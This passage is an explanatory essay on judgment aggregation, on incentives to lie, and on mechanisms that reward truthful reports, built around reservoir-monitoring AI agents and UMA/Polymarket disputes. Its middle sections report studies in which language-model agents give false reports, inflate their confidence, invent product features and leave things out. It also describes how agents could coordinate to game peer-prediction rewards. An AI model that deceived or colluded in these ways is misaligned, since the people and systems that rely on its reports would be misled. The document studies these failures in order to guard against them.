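If each condition is true 20% of the time, a cut is due in only 4% of months, so a group that never cut would be right 96% of the time. The conclusion-based procedure's 96.5% accuracy is only slightly better, and the procedure misses more than half of the months in which a cut is due. If a missed trigger could leave the intake pipes dry, the premise-based procedure may be the better choice despite its lower overall accuracy.

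The model also gives the probability that a cut is due once the votes are known. A vote of 5 to 2 multiplies the odds that a condition is true by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7. With q = 0.5, each condition is then 93% likely to be true, and the chance that both are true is 86%. With q = 0.2, the chance that both are true is still 58%. The 4 to 3 vote against the cut adds no information, because it only combines judgements the agents have already given. The premise-based procedure does worse on average when q = 0.2 because it also requires a cut after two 4 to 3 votes, when the chance that a cut is due is 14%.

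These figures depend on the agents' errors being independent. If all seven get their forecast from the same weather service, the vote on the forecast is much weaker evidence than the model assumes.

### Being right for the right reasons

A group can reach the right verdict even when it is wrong about the conditions. Suppose a rule requires a cut only when the level and the forecast are both low. If only the level is low, agents that believe only the forecast is low will still correctly decide against a cut.

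The premise-based procedure gets both conditions right with probability M², or 76.4% in the example, whichever conditions are true. For the conclusion-based procedure, Bovens and Rabinowicz calculate a 47.8% chance that a majority of the agents are each right about both conditions. They prove that the premise-based procedure is never worse by this standard. If at least four agents are each right about both conditions, the majority on each condition must be correct, but the majorities can also be correct when they consist of different agents.

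Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, consider part of this comparison unfair. Bovens and Rabinowicz had also tested a version of conclusion-based voting that gives a position on the reasons by adopting a complete set of opinions only if more than half of the agents share it. They counted every case without such a majority as an error. Hartmann and Sprenger instead adopt the most common set of opinions. In the reservoir vote, that is the view of A, B and C, so the agents would cut.

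The premise-based procedure still performed better, though often only slightly. Hartmann and Sprenger prove that if p is above 0.5, the premise-based procedure has the best chance of any unbiased procedure of getting every condition right. An unbiased procedure treats a proposition and its negation alike, so it does not favour "low" over "not low". Their result holds however likely the conditions are, and whether or not low levels and low forecasts tend to occur together, but it requires equally competent agents that err independently. Geoffroy de Clippel and Kfir Eliaz let competence vary and also found the premise-based procedure better than the conclusion-based one most of the time, according to *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*.

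Hartmann and Sprenger acknowledge that the reasons do not always matter. If a city council rejects a new harbour because it wrongly thinks there is no demand, and the harbour would have ruined a marine reserve, its mistake does no harm. But a rejected job applicant can contest a decision that rests on a false reason, even if they were unsuitable. Reasons would also matter to the reservoir agents if another rule relied on them. For example, if two low months in a row triggered a deeper cut, wrongly recording a low level this month could trigger that cut by mistake next month.

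### Lying about a condition

Agents that care only about the final decision have a reason to lie in a premise-based vote. Suppose D and E believe that the level is low but the forecast is not, so they think no cut is due. If they tell the truth, the group cuts. If both instead say that the level is not low, that condition fails 4 to 3 and there is no cut.

With majorities of 5 to 2, D could not have changed the result alone, but it loses nothing by trying. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List show that an agent that wants the group to share its conclusion can do no better than to reject every condition if it thinks the cut is not due, and accept every condition if it thinks it is. If all seven agents do this, each condition fails 4 to 3. The premise-based procedure then always gives the same answer as a direct vote on the conclusion, and the votes no longer show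 what the agents believe about the water.

The other procedures that reach a verdict on the conditions are no safer. With a supermajority of five and inference, D can block the cut alone, because its false vote reduces support for "the level is low" from five to four. In the distance-based procedure, the same lie produces a tie between cutting and not cutting, since each contradicts nine votes. If E also lies, there is no cut.

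Dietrich and List prove that a procedure is safe from such manipulation exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A procedure is independent if its verdict on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition. It is monotonic if extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it. The premise-based procedure is not independent, because votes on the level affect the verdict on the cut.

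For rules like the reservoir agreement, which join several conditions with "and" or "or", they also prove that only a dictatorship is safe from manipulation while working for all rational ballots, always giving a complete and consistent verdict, and allowing each proposition to pass or fail depending on the votes. Conclusion-based voting and a supermajority without inference can avoid this result only because they leave some questions open.

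Whether agents vote honestly also depends on their motives. Premise-based voting is strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by lying, if the agents care only about the group getting the conditions right. Conclusion-based voting is strategy-proof if each agent wants the group's conclusion to match its own honest opinion. Neither is strategy-proof for F and G if their owners want to keep pumping whatever the facts are. Dietrich and List describe a similar case, in which an oil company owner believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but doesn't want a group to conclude this, because the group would then raise taxes. No way of counting votes removes that motive, but payments for truthful reports might.

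### Why computational hardness offers little protection

Agents might be unable to gain by lying if finding a useful lie required an enormous calculation. Endriss and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can manipulate the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, assuming the agent wants the group's verdict to match its own opinions on as many propositions as possible. This means that, unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

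Endriss and colleagues prove that manipulation can be computationally hard by turning a famously hard problem into a vote. The problem is to determine whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables of a complicated logical formula makes the whole formula true. The vote has three agents, its premises are the variables, and its conclusion contains the formula. One agent has the deciding vote on nearly all the premises, and can manipulate the result only if it finds an assignment that makes the formula true. Manipulation is therefore hard because of the number of premises and the complexity of the rule, even with only three agents.

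The reservoir rule has two premises, so each agent has only four consistent ballots. If D knows how the others will vote, it can try all four almost instantly. Even a rule with ten premises would allow only 1,024. The theorem concerns the worst case as rules grow. Endriss and colleagues warn against assuming that such results provide protection in practice.

When a rule requires every condition to be true, an agent that wants to prevent a cut doesn't need to search for its best strategy, which is to reject all the conditions, however many there are. The agents could make this lie harder by signing and exchanging their sensor readings before voting. If D had already signed a reading of 39.95 m, its vote that the level was not below 40.0 m would contradict that reading.

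## Why agents misreport and how truth can be rewarded

The seven agents that measure the reservoir must also draw less from it if it is low. Each report of "below" may reduce the water available to the agent's own owner by 20 units a month. F and G lie for this reason. The other five have the same motive, and it grows in a dry year, when water is worth more. The earlier procedures were based on the assumption that at most two agents lie, which is reliable only if the others have strong enough reasons to be honest.

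### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. It shows that if the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only which of several intervals its observation falls in.

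Suppose the level is equally likely to be anywhere from 39.5 m to 40.5 m, and only F can see it. The others want to act on the true level, while F wants them to act as if it were 12 cm higher. If they believed F's figures, F would add 12 cm. Once they learned to subtract 12 cm, F would add 24 cm, and so on, so exact figures can't stay believable.

Two vague messages can. F says "low" if the level is under some boundary and "high" otherwise, and the others assume the middle of whichever interval F names. Let 0 stand for 39.5 m and 1 for 40.5 m, let t be the boundary, and let b be F's bias, here 0.12. The two middles are t/2 and (1 + t)/2. At the boundary F must be indifferent between the messages, so the level it wants the others to assume, t + b, has to lie halfway between the middles:

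t + b = ½ × (t/2 + (1 + t)/2), which gives t = ½ − 2b

The boundary is therefore 0.26, or 39.76 m. The others assume 39.63 m when F says "low" and 40.13 m when it says "high". If the level is 39.70 m, F would like them to assume 39.82 m. Its only available lie is "high", but 40.13 m is further from 39.82 m than 39.63 m is, so F says "low". At a true level of 39.9 m, however, F says "high" and the others miss the trigger, even though F is following the strategy they expect.

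Fewer messages can stay believable as the bias grows. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculate a maximum of seven for a bias of 0.01, four for 0.04, three for 0.08 and two for 0.12. From 0.25 upwards, messages carry no information. F's real motive is worse than any of these biases, because F wants no cut whatever the level is. It will always send whichever message makes a cut least likely, so the others learn nothing from it.

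When evidence is easy to provide and check, silence becomes suspicious, as *Verification Required* (2026) explains. Suppose each agent has a tamper-proof sensor log. The agent with the highest reading will show its log, because a high reading helps prevent a cut. The others then assume that the silent agents have lower readings, so the agent with the next-highest reading shows its log too, and so on down to the lowest. The argument fails if an agent can plausibly claim that its log is missing.

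### What language models do with private information

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's position and collected 39,569 messages. The models rarely hid anything. They stated the true number plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But the receiver was a statistical program that had learned how each model exaggerated, so exaggerating didn't raise the sender's payoff and being vague would have lowered it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do if deception raised their payoff. Some were capable of being vaguer. When the researchers told Gemini 3.5 Flash how many intervals to use, it named a correct interval in at least 84% of its messages.

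Models do misreport when a teammate can't check what they say. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), two simulated drones explored a grid. In each round, the first drone learned the values of four cells and reported a value for each to the second. The second drone chose a cell, then the first chose from the rest. The first drone was told to maximise the team's score first and its own second. Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of its 128 reports were false, with at least one in every run.

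In one round, two cells were worth 1 and 2. The first drone reported them as 2 and 0, so the second drone took the cell worth 1 and the first took the cell worth 2. The team's total was the same as with honest reports, so the instruction to put the team first gave no protection against the false report. Huang and colleagues did not run a version in which the first drone had nothing to gain, so some of the 72 false reports may have been mistakes.

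A better comparison comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Groups of six agents each found material for a search query and stated how confident they were that it was relevant, and the researchers then asked them again with the same evidence. When the researchers told the agents that the two most confident would be selected and benefit, stated confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they asked neutrally. Of the eligible agents, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection.

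Telling agents to be honest may not be enough. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings in a simulated market. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even though they had been told to be truthful.

Agents can also leave things out. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three traders different pieces of information about a yes-or-no question and let them bet on the answer. In 99% of markets, the traders' public comments were on average much shorter than their private notes and differed from them in content. Short comments aren't necessarily deceptive, but these did not make the market's prices more accurate.

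### Why a median does not remove the motive

Taking the median vote is a well-known way to remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the agents vote on how large the cut should be, and their favourite sizes are 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. Their preferences are single-peaked, which means that each agent likes a result less the further that result is from its favourite in either direction. The median is 15%. The agent that favours 20% would like a larger cut, but it can't get one by lying. If it claims to favour 30%, or any other size above 15%, the median stays at 15%. If it claims to favour a size below 15%, the median falls, which it likes even less.

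According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Duncan Black first showed in 1948 that the median is strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified which other rules have this property. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) explains that his answer uses "phantom voters", fixed votes that the designer adds before taking the median. For example, adding four phantom votes at the bottom of the scale and two at the top makes the third-lowest of seven real votes the median.

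The theorem covers honest reporting of preferences, but the reservoir agents need honest reports of sensor readings. F wants the recorded level to be as high as possible, whatever its sensor shows. Its preferred level is therefore 40.60 m or more, and reporting such a figure is honest in Moulin's sense. Taking the median limits how far F can move the result but gives F no reason to reveal its reading. Under this rule, even an agent that wants the group to record the correct level may report too low a figure to offset the false reports it expects from F and G.

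### Audits and bonds

The agents could instead pay someone to check reports at random against a trusted instrument and fine any agent whose report is false. Lying doesn't pay if

probability of an audit × penalty > gain from lying

If avoiding the cut is worth 10 to F's owner and the auditor checks 5% of reports, the penalty must be above 200. Checking half the reports would lower that threshold to 20, but the audits would cost ten times as much.

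Audits make mistakes too. Suppose an audit catches 90% of lies but also wrongly flags 10% of honest reports. Lying then raises the chance of a fine by only 80 percentage points per audit, so the penalty must exceed 10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 250. With a penalty of 250, an honest agent loses an average of 1.25 a month to mistaken fines. If the penalty is too harsh, honest agents may prefer to leave the agreement.

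A fine deters only an agent that can pay it. An owner could avoid the fine by shutting down a convicted agent and starting another under a new name. The agreement can prevent this by requiring each agent to deposit a bond in advance. With a penalty of 250, the seven agents would have to deposit 1,750 in total to deter lies that gain 10 each.

The auditor also has to allow for honest error. A working sensor can be off by 0.3 m, so a fair audit can punish only reports further than that from the true level. If the true level is 39.9 m, the audit would catch F's report of 40.60 m and even a smaller lie of 40.25 m, but not 40.15 m. If F and G both reported 40.15 m, Marzullo's interval method would still leave the agents undecided. Repeated exaggeration would eventually show up as an average error well above zero, but if the auditor checks 5% of monthly reports, collecting twelve audited readings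 from F would take about 20 years.

Some facts can't be audited, and the only evidence is complaints from people who were harmed. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for online marketplaces based on such complaints. Honest sellers receive some complaints too, so the penalty applies only to complaints above their normal rate. It is also harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers check their claims less carefully. The language models acting as sellers invented far fewer product features when lying reduced their sales. But this effect depended on a note, added by the researchers whenever a seller's rating fell, that prompted the model to reconsider what it had done. A penalty may therefore have little effect on an agent that doesn't connect it with its own lie.

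### Paying for accurate confidence

An agent that is unsure can report a probability instead of yes or no. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an agent gets its highest expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. One example is the Brier score. Zhou and colleagues use the version 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. An agent that believes there is a 70% chance of a low level expects a score of 0.79 if it reports 70%, but only 0.75 if it reports 90%.

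Scoring no longer guarantees honesty when the report also decides something the agent cares about. Suppose the agents will cut if F puts the chance of a low level at 50% or more, and F believes it is 51%. Reporting 49% lowers F's expected score by only 0.02² = 0.0004, but spares its owner a loss of 10 from the cut. To make honesty the better choice for F, the agents would have to multiply the score by more than 25,000, and by even more if F's belief were closer to 50%. In the experiment with search queries, adding a Brier score reduced the inflation of confidence from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

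Zhou and colleagues first cancel the agent's benefit from the verdict. In the reservoir example, the group would charge F 10 in every month without a cut. F would then have nothing to gain from the verdict, so even a small score would reward honesty. Their full mechanism also charges an agent for any harm its report causes the agents it displaces, and pays scores only for randomly audited reports.

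In a test of this, agents could use a tool to look up the expected payoff of each possible report. With a score alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. That fell to 2.1% when the benefit was also cancelled, and to 0.8% with the full mechanism.

The mechanism depends on someone knowing how large the benefit is. Only F's owner knows what the water is worth to its crops, and it has an incentive to understate the figure. In simulations where the estimate was wrong by 5%, even the full mechanism selected exactly the right agents in only 46.5% of cases. Rare audits also make payments erratic. When Zhou and colleagues audited only 10% of reports and raised the payments to compensate, the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing.

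### Scoring one report against another

If nobody can ever check the level, the agents' reports are the only evidence. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser showed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) how to reward honesty even then. Their method, peer prediction, pays an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) calls it the first mechanism to make honesty a strict equilibrium without verification, meaning that an agent that lies expects to earn less if everyone else is honest.

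Simply paying agents for matching reports would not ensure that they report truthfully. Suppose the level is low in 20% of months, and each sensor independently gives the right answer 75% of the time. When A's sensor reads "below", the chance that B's does too is only 46%, because low months are rare, so A is more likely to match B by reporting "not below".

Peer prediction avoids this by turning A's report into a forecast of B's. The organiser knows the statistics, so it treats "below" as a forecast that B has a 46% chance of saying "below", and "not below" as a forecast of 29%. It then scores the forecast against what B says, using a proper scoring rule. If A read "below", it believes the chance is 46%, so telling the truth earns the best expected score. But with the Brier score the advantage is only about 0.03, so the organiser would have to multiply the scores by at least 324 to outweigh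 a gain of 10.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not require the organiser to know the statistics. Each agent gives its own answer and forecasts what share of the agents will give each answer. It earns more if its answer is more common than the agents forecast, and if its own forecast is accurate. In a large group with the sensors above, 75% say "below" when the level is low, while the average forecast is 42%. When the level is not low, 25% say "below" and the average forecast is 33%. "Below" is therefore more common than forecast only when it is true. The original method requires a large group whose members agree on the underlying statistics. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) mentions a later version for small populations, which would suit seven agents better.

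### Using several questions at once

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a simpler method for agents that answer many similar yes-or-no questions. Suppose A earns 100 if it matches B on one question, but loses 100 if its answer to a second question matches B's answer to a third. An agent that always gives the popular answer gains nothing, because it matches B equally often in both comparisons.

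The table shows the average payment per question with the same sensors, assuming that the questions are independent:

| What A and B do | A's pay for matching only | A's pay with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both report what they read | 62.5 | 8 |
| A always says "not below", B is honest | 65 | 0 |
| Both always say "not below" | 100 | 0 |
| A reports the opposite, B is honest | 37.5 | −8 |
| Both report the opposite | 62.5 | 8 |
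| Both say "below" on a random half of the questions, the same half for both | 100 | 50 |

With the deduction, A does best by reporting honestly if B does too. If each answer counts once towards a reward and once towards a deduction, A loses about 23 on average by lying about a single "below" reading, which is more than the 10 its owner would gain from avoiding a cut.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. Its correlated agreement mechanism rewards any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance would produce. For example, if one sensor's "low" often accompanies another's "fairly low", that pair counts as a match. The paper proves that no equilibrium gives agents a higher reward than honest reporting does, and that honest reporting earns a strictly higher reward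 than answering without looking.

Their guarantee allows some lies that don't reduce an agent's reward. If "low" and "fairly low" are positively correlated with exactly the same answers from other agents, an agent can report one in place of the other. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) rules this out by requiring that no two answers share the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. The organiser must know these patterns or, in another version of the mechanism, learn them from a large number of answers.

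### How agents can earn the reward without the truth

Honest reporting is only one of several equilibria. If B always says "not below", A earns an average of 0 whatever it reports, so it has no reason to start telling the truth. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that such uninformative equilibria are unstable when agents' readings are positively correlated. If a few agents start reporting what they see, the others earn more by joining them. That is reassuring for agents that care only about the payment, but F and G also care about the water, so they have a reason to keep giving uninformative reports.

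More seriously, the last row of the table shows that two agents following the same arbitrary pattern earn 50 per question, over six times as much as honest agents, without looking at the water. The proofs don't cover this case because they rely on the assumption that each agent's answers depend only on its own readings. Agents with a private channel could agree on such a pattern, for example answering "below" to every odd-numbered question.

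Agents built on the same model may coordinate their answers without communicating. If they respond to the same quirk in a question's wording, their answers will match more often than chance, and the mechanism will reward them. Training agents on these rewards could strengthen the habit. Pairing agents that use different models and different sensors makes such matches less likely. Auditing some of the questions also helps, because answers that follow a pattern unrelated to the water will fail the audits.

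Stakes outside the mechanism can outweigh any fixed payment. If avoiding the cut is worth 30 to F's owner, F will accept an average loss of 23 to misreport. The organiser can raise the payments, but must fund the increase and can't be sure what the highest stake is. A bribe from someone who gains from a false verdict has the same effect.

The multi-question method also works poorly for the reservoir. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) assumes, in deriving the expected reward, that the agents' signals on the questions used for deductions are independent. Water levels change slowly, so if the level is low on Monday, it is probably low on Tuesday and Wednesday. Honest agents' reports would then match as often across different days as on the same day, and the deduction would cancel their reward. The questions would have to come from different seasons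 or reservoirs, and there is no second question for a trigger that can occur only once.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to written answers. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one agent's answer, first without seeing a second agent's answer and then after reading it. The second agent's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, so it scores higher if its answer helps the expert predict the first agent's answer.

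Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though it used no correct answers and the expert model was only about a sixtieth of Llama's size. In another test, the researchers compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved, and fell below 50% in only one pairing.

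The method worked best on subjects that require reasoning. Across areas of mathematics, the correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80, but for general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that less accurate answers tended to score higher. Whether an event occurred is usually closer to general knowledge than to mathematics, so the method may work poorly for disputed triggers. The models tested are also now old, and the test did not involve agents with private sensor readings.

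The results also depended on how many agents lied. In groups of four, a single deceptive agent scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive agents scored above them. With a smaller expert, honest agents still outscored two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed. Qiu and colleagues say that guarantees against collusion remain a challenging problem.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards agents using the determinant of a table that counts how often each pair of answers occurs. With the sensors above, two honest agents both say "below" with probability 0.1625, both say "not below" with probability 0.4625, and give each of the two mismatched pairs with probability 0.1875, so the determinant is 0.1625 × 0.4625 − 0.1875² = 0.04. If either agent always gives the same answer, the determinant is zero. The paper proves that honesty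 earns the most against an honest peer, although an agent that consistently swaps the two answers earns just as much.

### Whether models respond to the incentives

All these mechanisms assume that agents work out which action benefits them most and then take it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this with rules that assign agents to places according to the preferences they report. The models mostly told the truth under two rules that make honesty the best strategy, and misreported more under two that agents can manipulate. Under one of the manipulable rules, misreporting often got the models worse places, so they had responded to the chance to manipulate without knowing how to benefit from it.

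Whether an agent reports truthfully can depend as much on the model as on the rule. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran an auction in which an agent does best to bid what the item is worth to it, which was 90. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B made a truthful winning bid in one of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. A penalty that would deter a perfectly rational agent from misreporting may therefore not deter the model that actually reads the sensor.

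## Procedures for challenging a reported fact

Audits cost money even when nobody doubts the reports. An optimistic oracle avoids most of that cost by accepting a report automatically unless someone challenges it. UMA (Universal Market Access), a blockchain protocol, provides a well-known one. Polymarket, the betting site in the Paris thermometer case, uses it for all its bets except those on whether a price will go up or down.

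### Accepted unless someone objects

According to UMA, each request to the oracle comes with instructions for settling the question, a reward, a bond and a challenge period. A proposer deposits the bond and gives an answer. If nobody objects before the period ends, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back along with the reward. Anyone who objects must also deposit a bond. The dispute then goes to a vote among people who have staked UMA's tokens (locked them up as a deposit).

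Polymarket adds a step. The first challenge only starts a new round of proposals, and token holders vote only if someone challenges the second proposal too. These are the usual terms, according to Polymarket and UMA's *FAQs*:

| | UMA in general | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | varies by request | $750 |
| Challenge period | 2 hours to 2 days | 2 hours |
| Time to settle a dispute by vote | 2 to 4 days | 4 to 6 days |

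UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. Kota reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. That is higher than the 0.2% of requests that go to a vote, perhaps because a first challenge on Polymarket need not lead to one.

A low dispute rate is only reassuring if people are checking the proposals. It would also be low if nobody was looking.

### Who will challenge a false report

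In an example from UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, each side deposits $10,000 in a digital currency. The winner gets its own deposit back plus half of the loser's, and UMA keeps the other half. If the winner received the loser's whole deposit, a dishonest proposer who was about to be caught could challenge their own claim first and lose nothing.

On these terms, a challenger gains half a bond by winning and loses a whole bond by losing, so a challenge is profitable on average only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. That chance depends on how the voters will rule, so an agent that is certain of the fact but unsure of the voters may do better not to challenge.

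Checking also costs money. If checking a proposal costs $3 and a successful challenge to a $750 bond earns $375, checking pays only when more than one proposal in 125 is false. If every proposer is honest, the checkers earn nothing and have a reason to stop. Once they stop, proposers can lie without being challenged.

A $750 bond does little to deter a liar with a lot to gain. If a false verdict is worth $100,000 and any challenge would succeed, lying is profitable on average when the chance that nobody objects is more than 0.74%. With a $10,000 bond, that chance would have to be above 9%. But UMA warns that a very high bond may also keep out honest challengers who can't afford to match it. UMA suggests longer challenge periods for contracts such as insurance, where payouts are large, rare and not urgent.

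Polymarket's small bond can work because people who bet on the true outcome have their own money to protect, but they have to notice the false proposal within two hours. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* notes that the design assumes "someone is available to dispute any incorrect proposals", and leads into an account of a baseball bet that settled wrongly.

The reservoir agents have the opposite problem, because a false report of "not below" spares every owner a cut, so all seven may be willing to leave it unchallenged. If avoiding the cut is worth 10 to each owner, half the bond must exceed 10 to make a challenge attractive, so the bond must exceed 20 even if the challenger is sure to win. The agents could also let outsiders, such as a downstream town that suffers when the reservoir runs low, challenge reports.

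Another way to reduce false reports is to restrict who can make them. In September 2025, UMA introduced a list of approved proposers for markets that Polymarket selects. To join the list, a proposer needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy of at least 95%. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. A comparison of two months can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the kinds of bets on offer. Anyone can still challenge a false proposal from an approved proposer.

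### Voting for what others will vote for

UMA's voters have 24 hours to submit sealed votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens support it and at least 5 million tokens take part. Otherwise the vote moves to the next round. Anyone who votes for the losing answer or fails to vote loses about 0.1% of their stake, which goes to the majority.

UMA has no independent record of the truth, so it counts a vote as wrong if it differs from the majority. The method relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Thomas Schelling described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. When a fact is easy to check, the truth is the obvious choice for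 voters who can't see each other's votes.

But when voters are paid for matching answers, a voter who expects the majority to be wrong still does better by voting with it. UMA acknowledges that its penalties give voters a reason to side with the majority. It does not penalise dissent in votes on how to run the protocol, so that voters can express their personal opinions.

Since the penalties are small, UMA relies mainly on the value of its tokens. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their stake, and UMA expects the price to collapse if they certify something false. An attack is therefore unprofitable if

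value of the attackers' tokens × expected fall in price > gain from the false verdict

In July 2025, The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put the value of all UMA tokens at $95 million. Attackers who owned 65% of them would have held about $62 million in tokens, and would have lost $31 million if the price had halved. They might need fewer tokens, because the 65% threshold applies only to staked ones. The price might also barely fall if the facts were unclear enough for people to defend the verdict.

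### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Rewarding voters for agreement also makes the vote vulnerable to bribery, as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Suppose voters earn P for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises to pay slightly more than P, written P + ε, to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. Each voter then earns more by voting for the false answer, whatever the others do. If they all do so, the false answer wins and the briber pays nothing.

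The same bribe works with penalties. Take a voter with 10,000 staked UMA tokens, who would lose 10 for a wrong vote. The briber offers 11 tokens. Leaving aside the voter's share of other people's penalties, the results in tokens are:

| | True answer wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the true answer | 0 | −10 |
| Votes for the false answer, no bribe | −10 | 0 |
| Votes for the false answer, with the bribe | +1 | 0 |

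Without the bribe, the best vote is whichever the others choose. With it, the false answer is better in both columns.

A collapse in the token price would still hurt this voter, but one small vote is very unlikely to change the verdict, so the voter has little reason to consider that loss. The threat of a collapse mainly deters holders with enough tokens to decide the result. Sealed voting doesn't stop the bribe either, because the briber can check the votes once they become public.

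The bribe has weaknesses. Voters must believe that the briber will pay, although an automated contract holding the money could assure them of that. The briber also risks a large bill, because if 30% of the stake takes the bribe and the other 70% votes for the truth, the truth wins and the briber must pay everyone who accepted. Honest voters who expect enough others to resist may therefore refuse the bribe, especially if they value the protocol's reputation more than a few tokens.

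### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Donald Trump would secure a deal for Ukraine's rare earth minerals by the end of the month. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports that the market settled as "yes" on 25 March, although nobody had confirmed a deal. UMA's voters can also rule that a proposal came too early, which would have been a suitable ruling here because the question had six days left to run.

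One token holder allegedly used three accounts to vote with 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. CryptoSlate and ForkLog both took this figure from the journalist Colin Wu, so they don't independently confirm it. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

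Under UMA's current 65% rule, a quarter of the votes would not have been enough, so other voters must have supplied at least another 40% of the votes cast. They may have had bets of their own, misjudged the evidence or expected the large holder's side to win. In the last case, the penalty for dissent would have helped a holder with a minority of the votes to win.

Later investigations suggest that the problem persists. The Wall Street Journal found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest accounts held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. This doesn't prove that voters ruled dishonestly, since people who follow a subject closely may both bet on it and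 judge it well. But a court would not normally let a judge bet on a case. In July, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit alleges the process is open to manipulation.

The reservoir agents could avoid this conflict by having someone with no interest in the water decide challenges.

### What counts as a suit

Another dispute in 2025 was over whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit before July. The rule required a photograph or video of him "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that seemed to be of the same fabric but were less traditionally cut. UMA's voters eventually ruled that this was not a suit. The Defiant reported that people had traded $242 million on the question by then.

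Everyone could see the same photographs, so better evidence would not have settled the matter. Some bettors argued that the outfit met most definitions of a suit, while others found the jacket too stylised. A UMA community member quoted by DL News argued on Discord that the voters' own opinions were irrelevant, because the criteria depended on whether the media believed it was a suit. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether voters should judge the outfit themselves or go by the media's view, as well as about whether it was a suit.

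An earlier ruling may also have influenced the vote. The Defiant reported that UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Voters had reason to follow that precedent both for consistency and because it was a natural Schelling point for predicting the majority. The votes alone don't distinguish voters who agreed with the precedent from those who merely expected it to win.

The ten largest voters held tokens equal to about 30% of the average turnout, but The Defiant found no proof of manipulation, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied it. Spreading the tokens among more people would have reduced the risk of manipulation but left "suit" undefined. A clearer rule could have defined it, for example by making the bet depend on whether at least three of five named news agencies called the outfit a suit in their reports.

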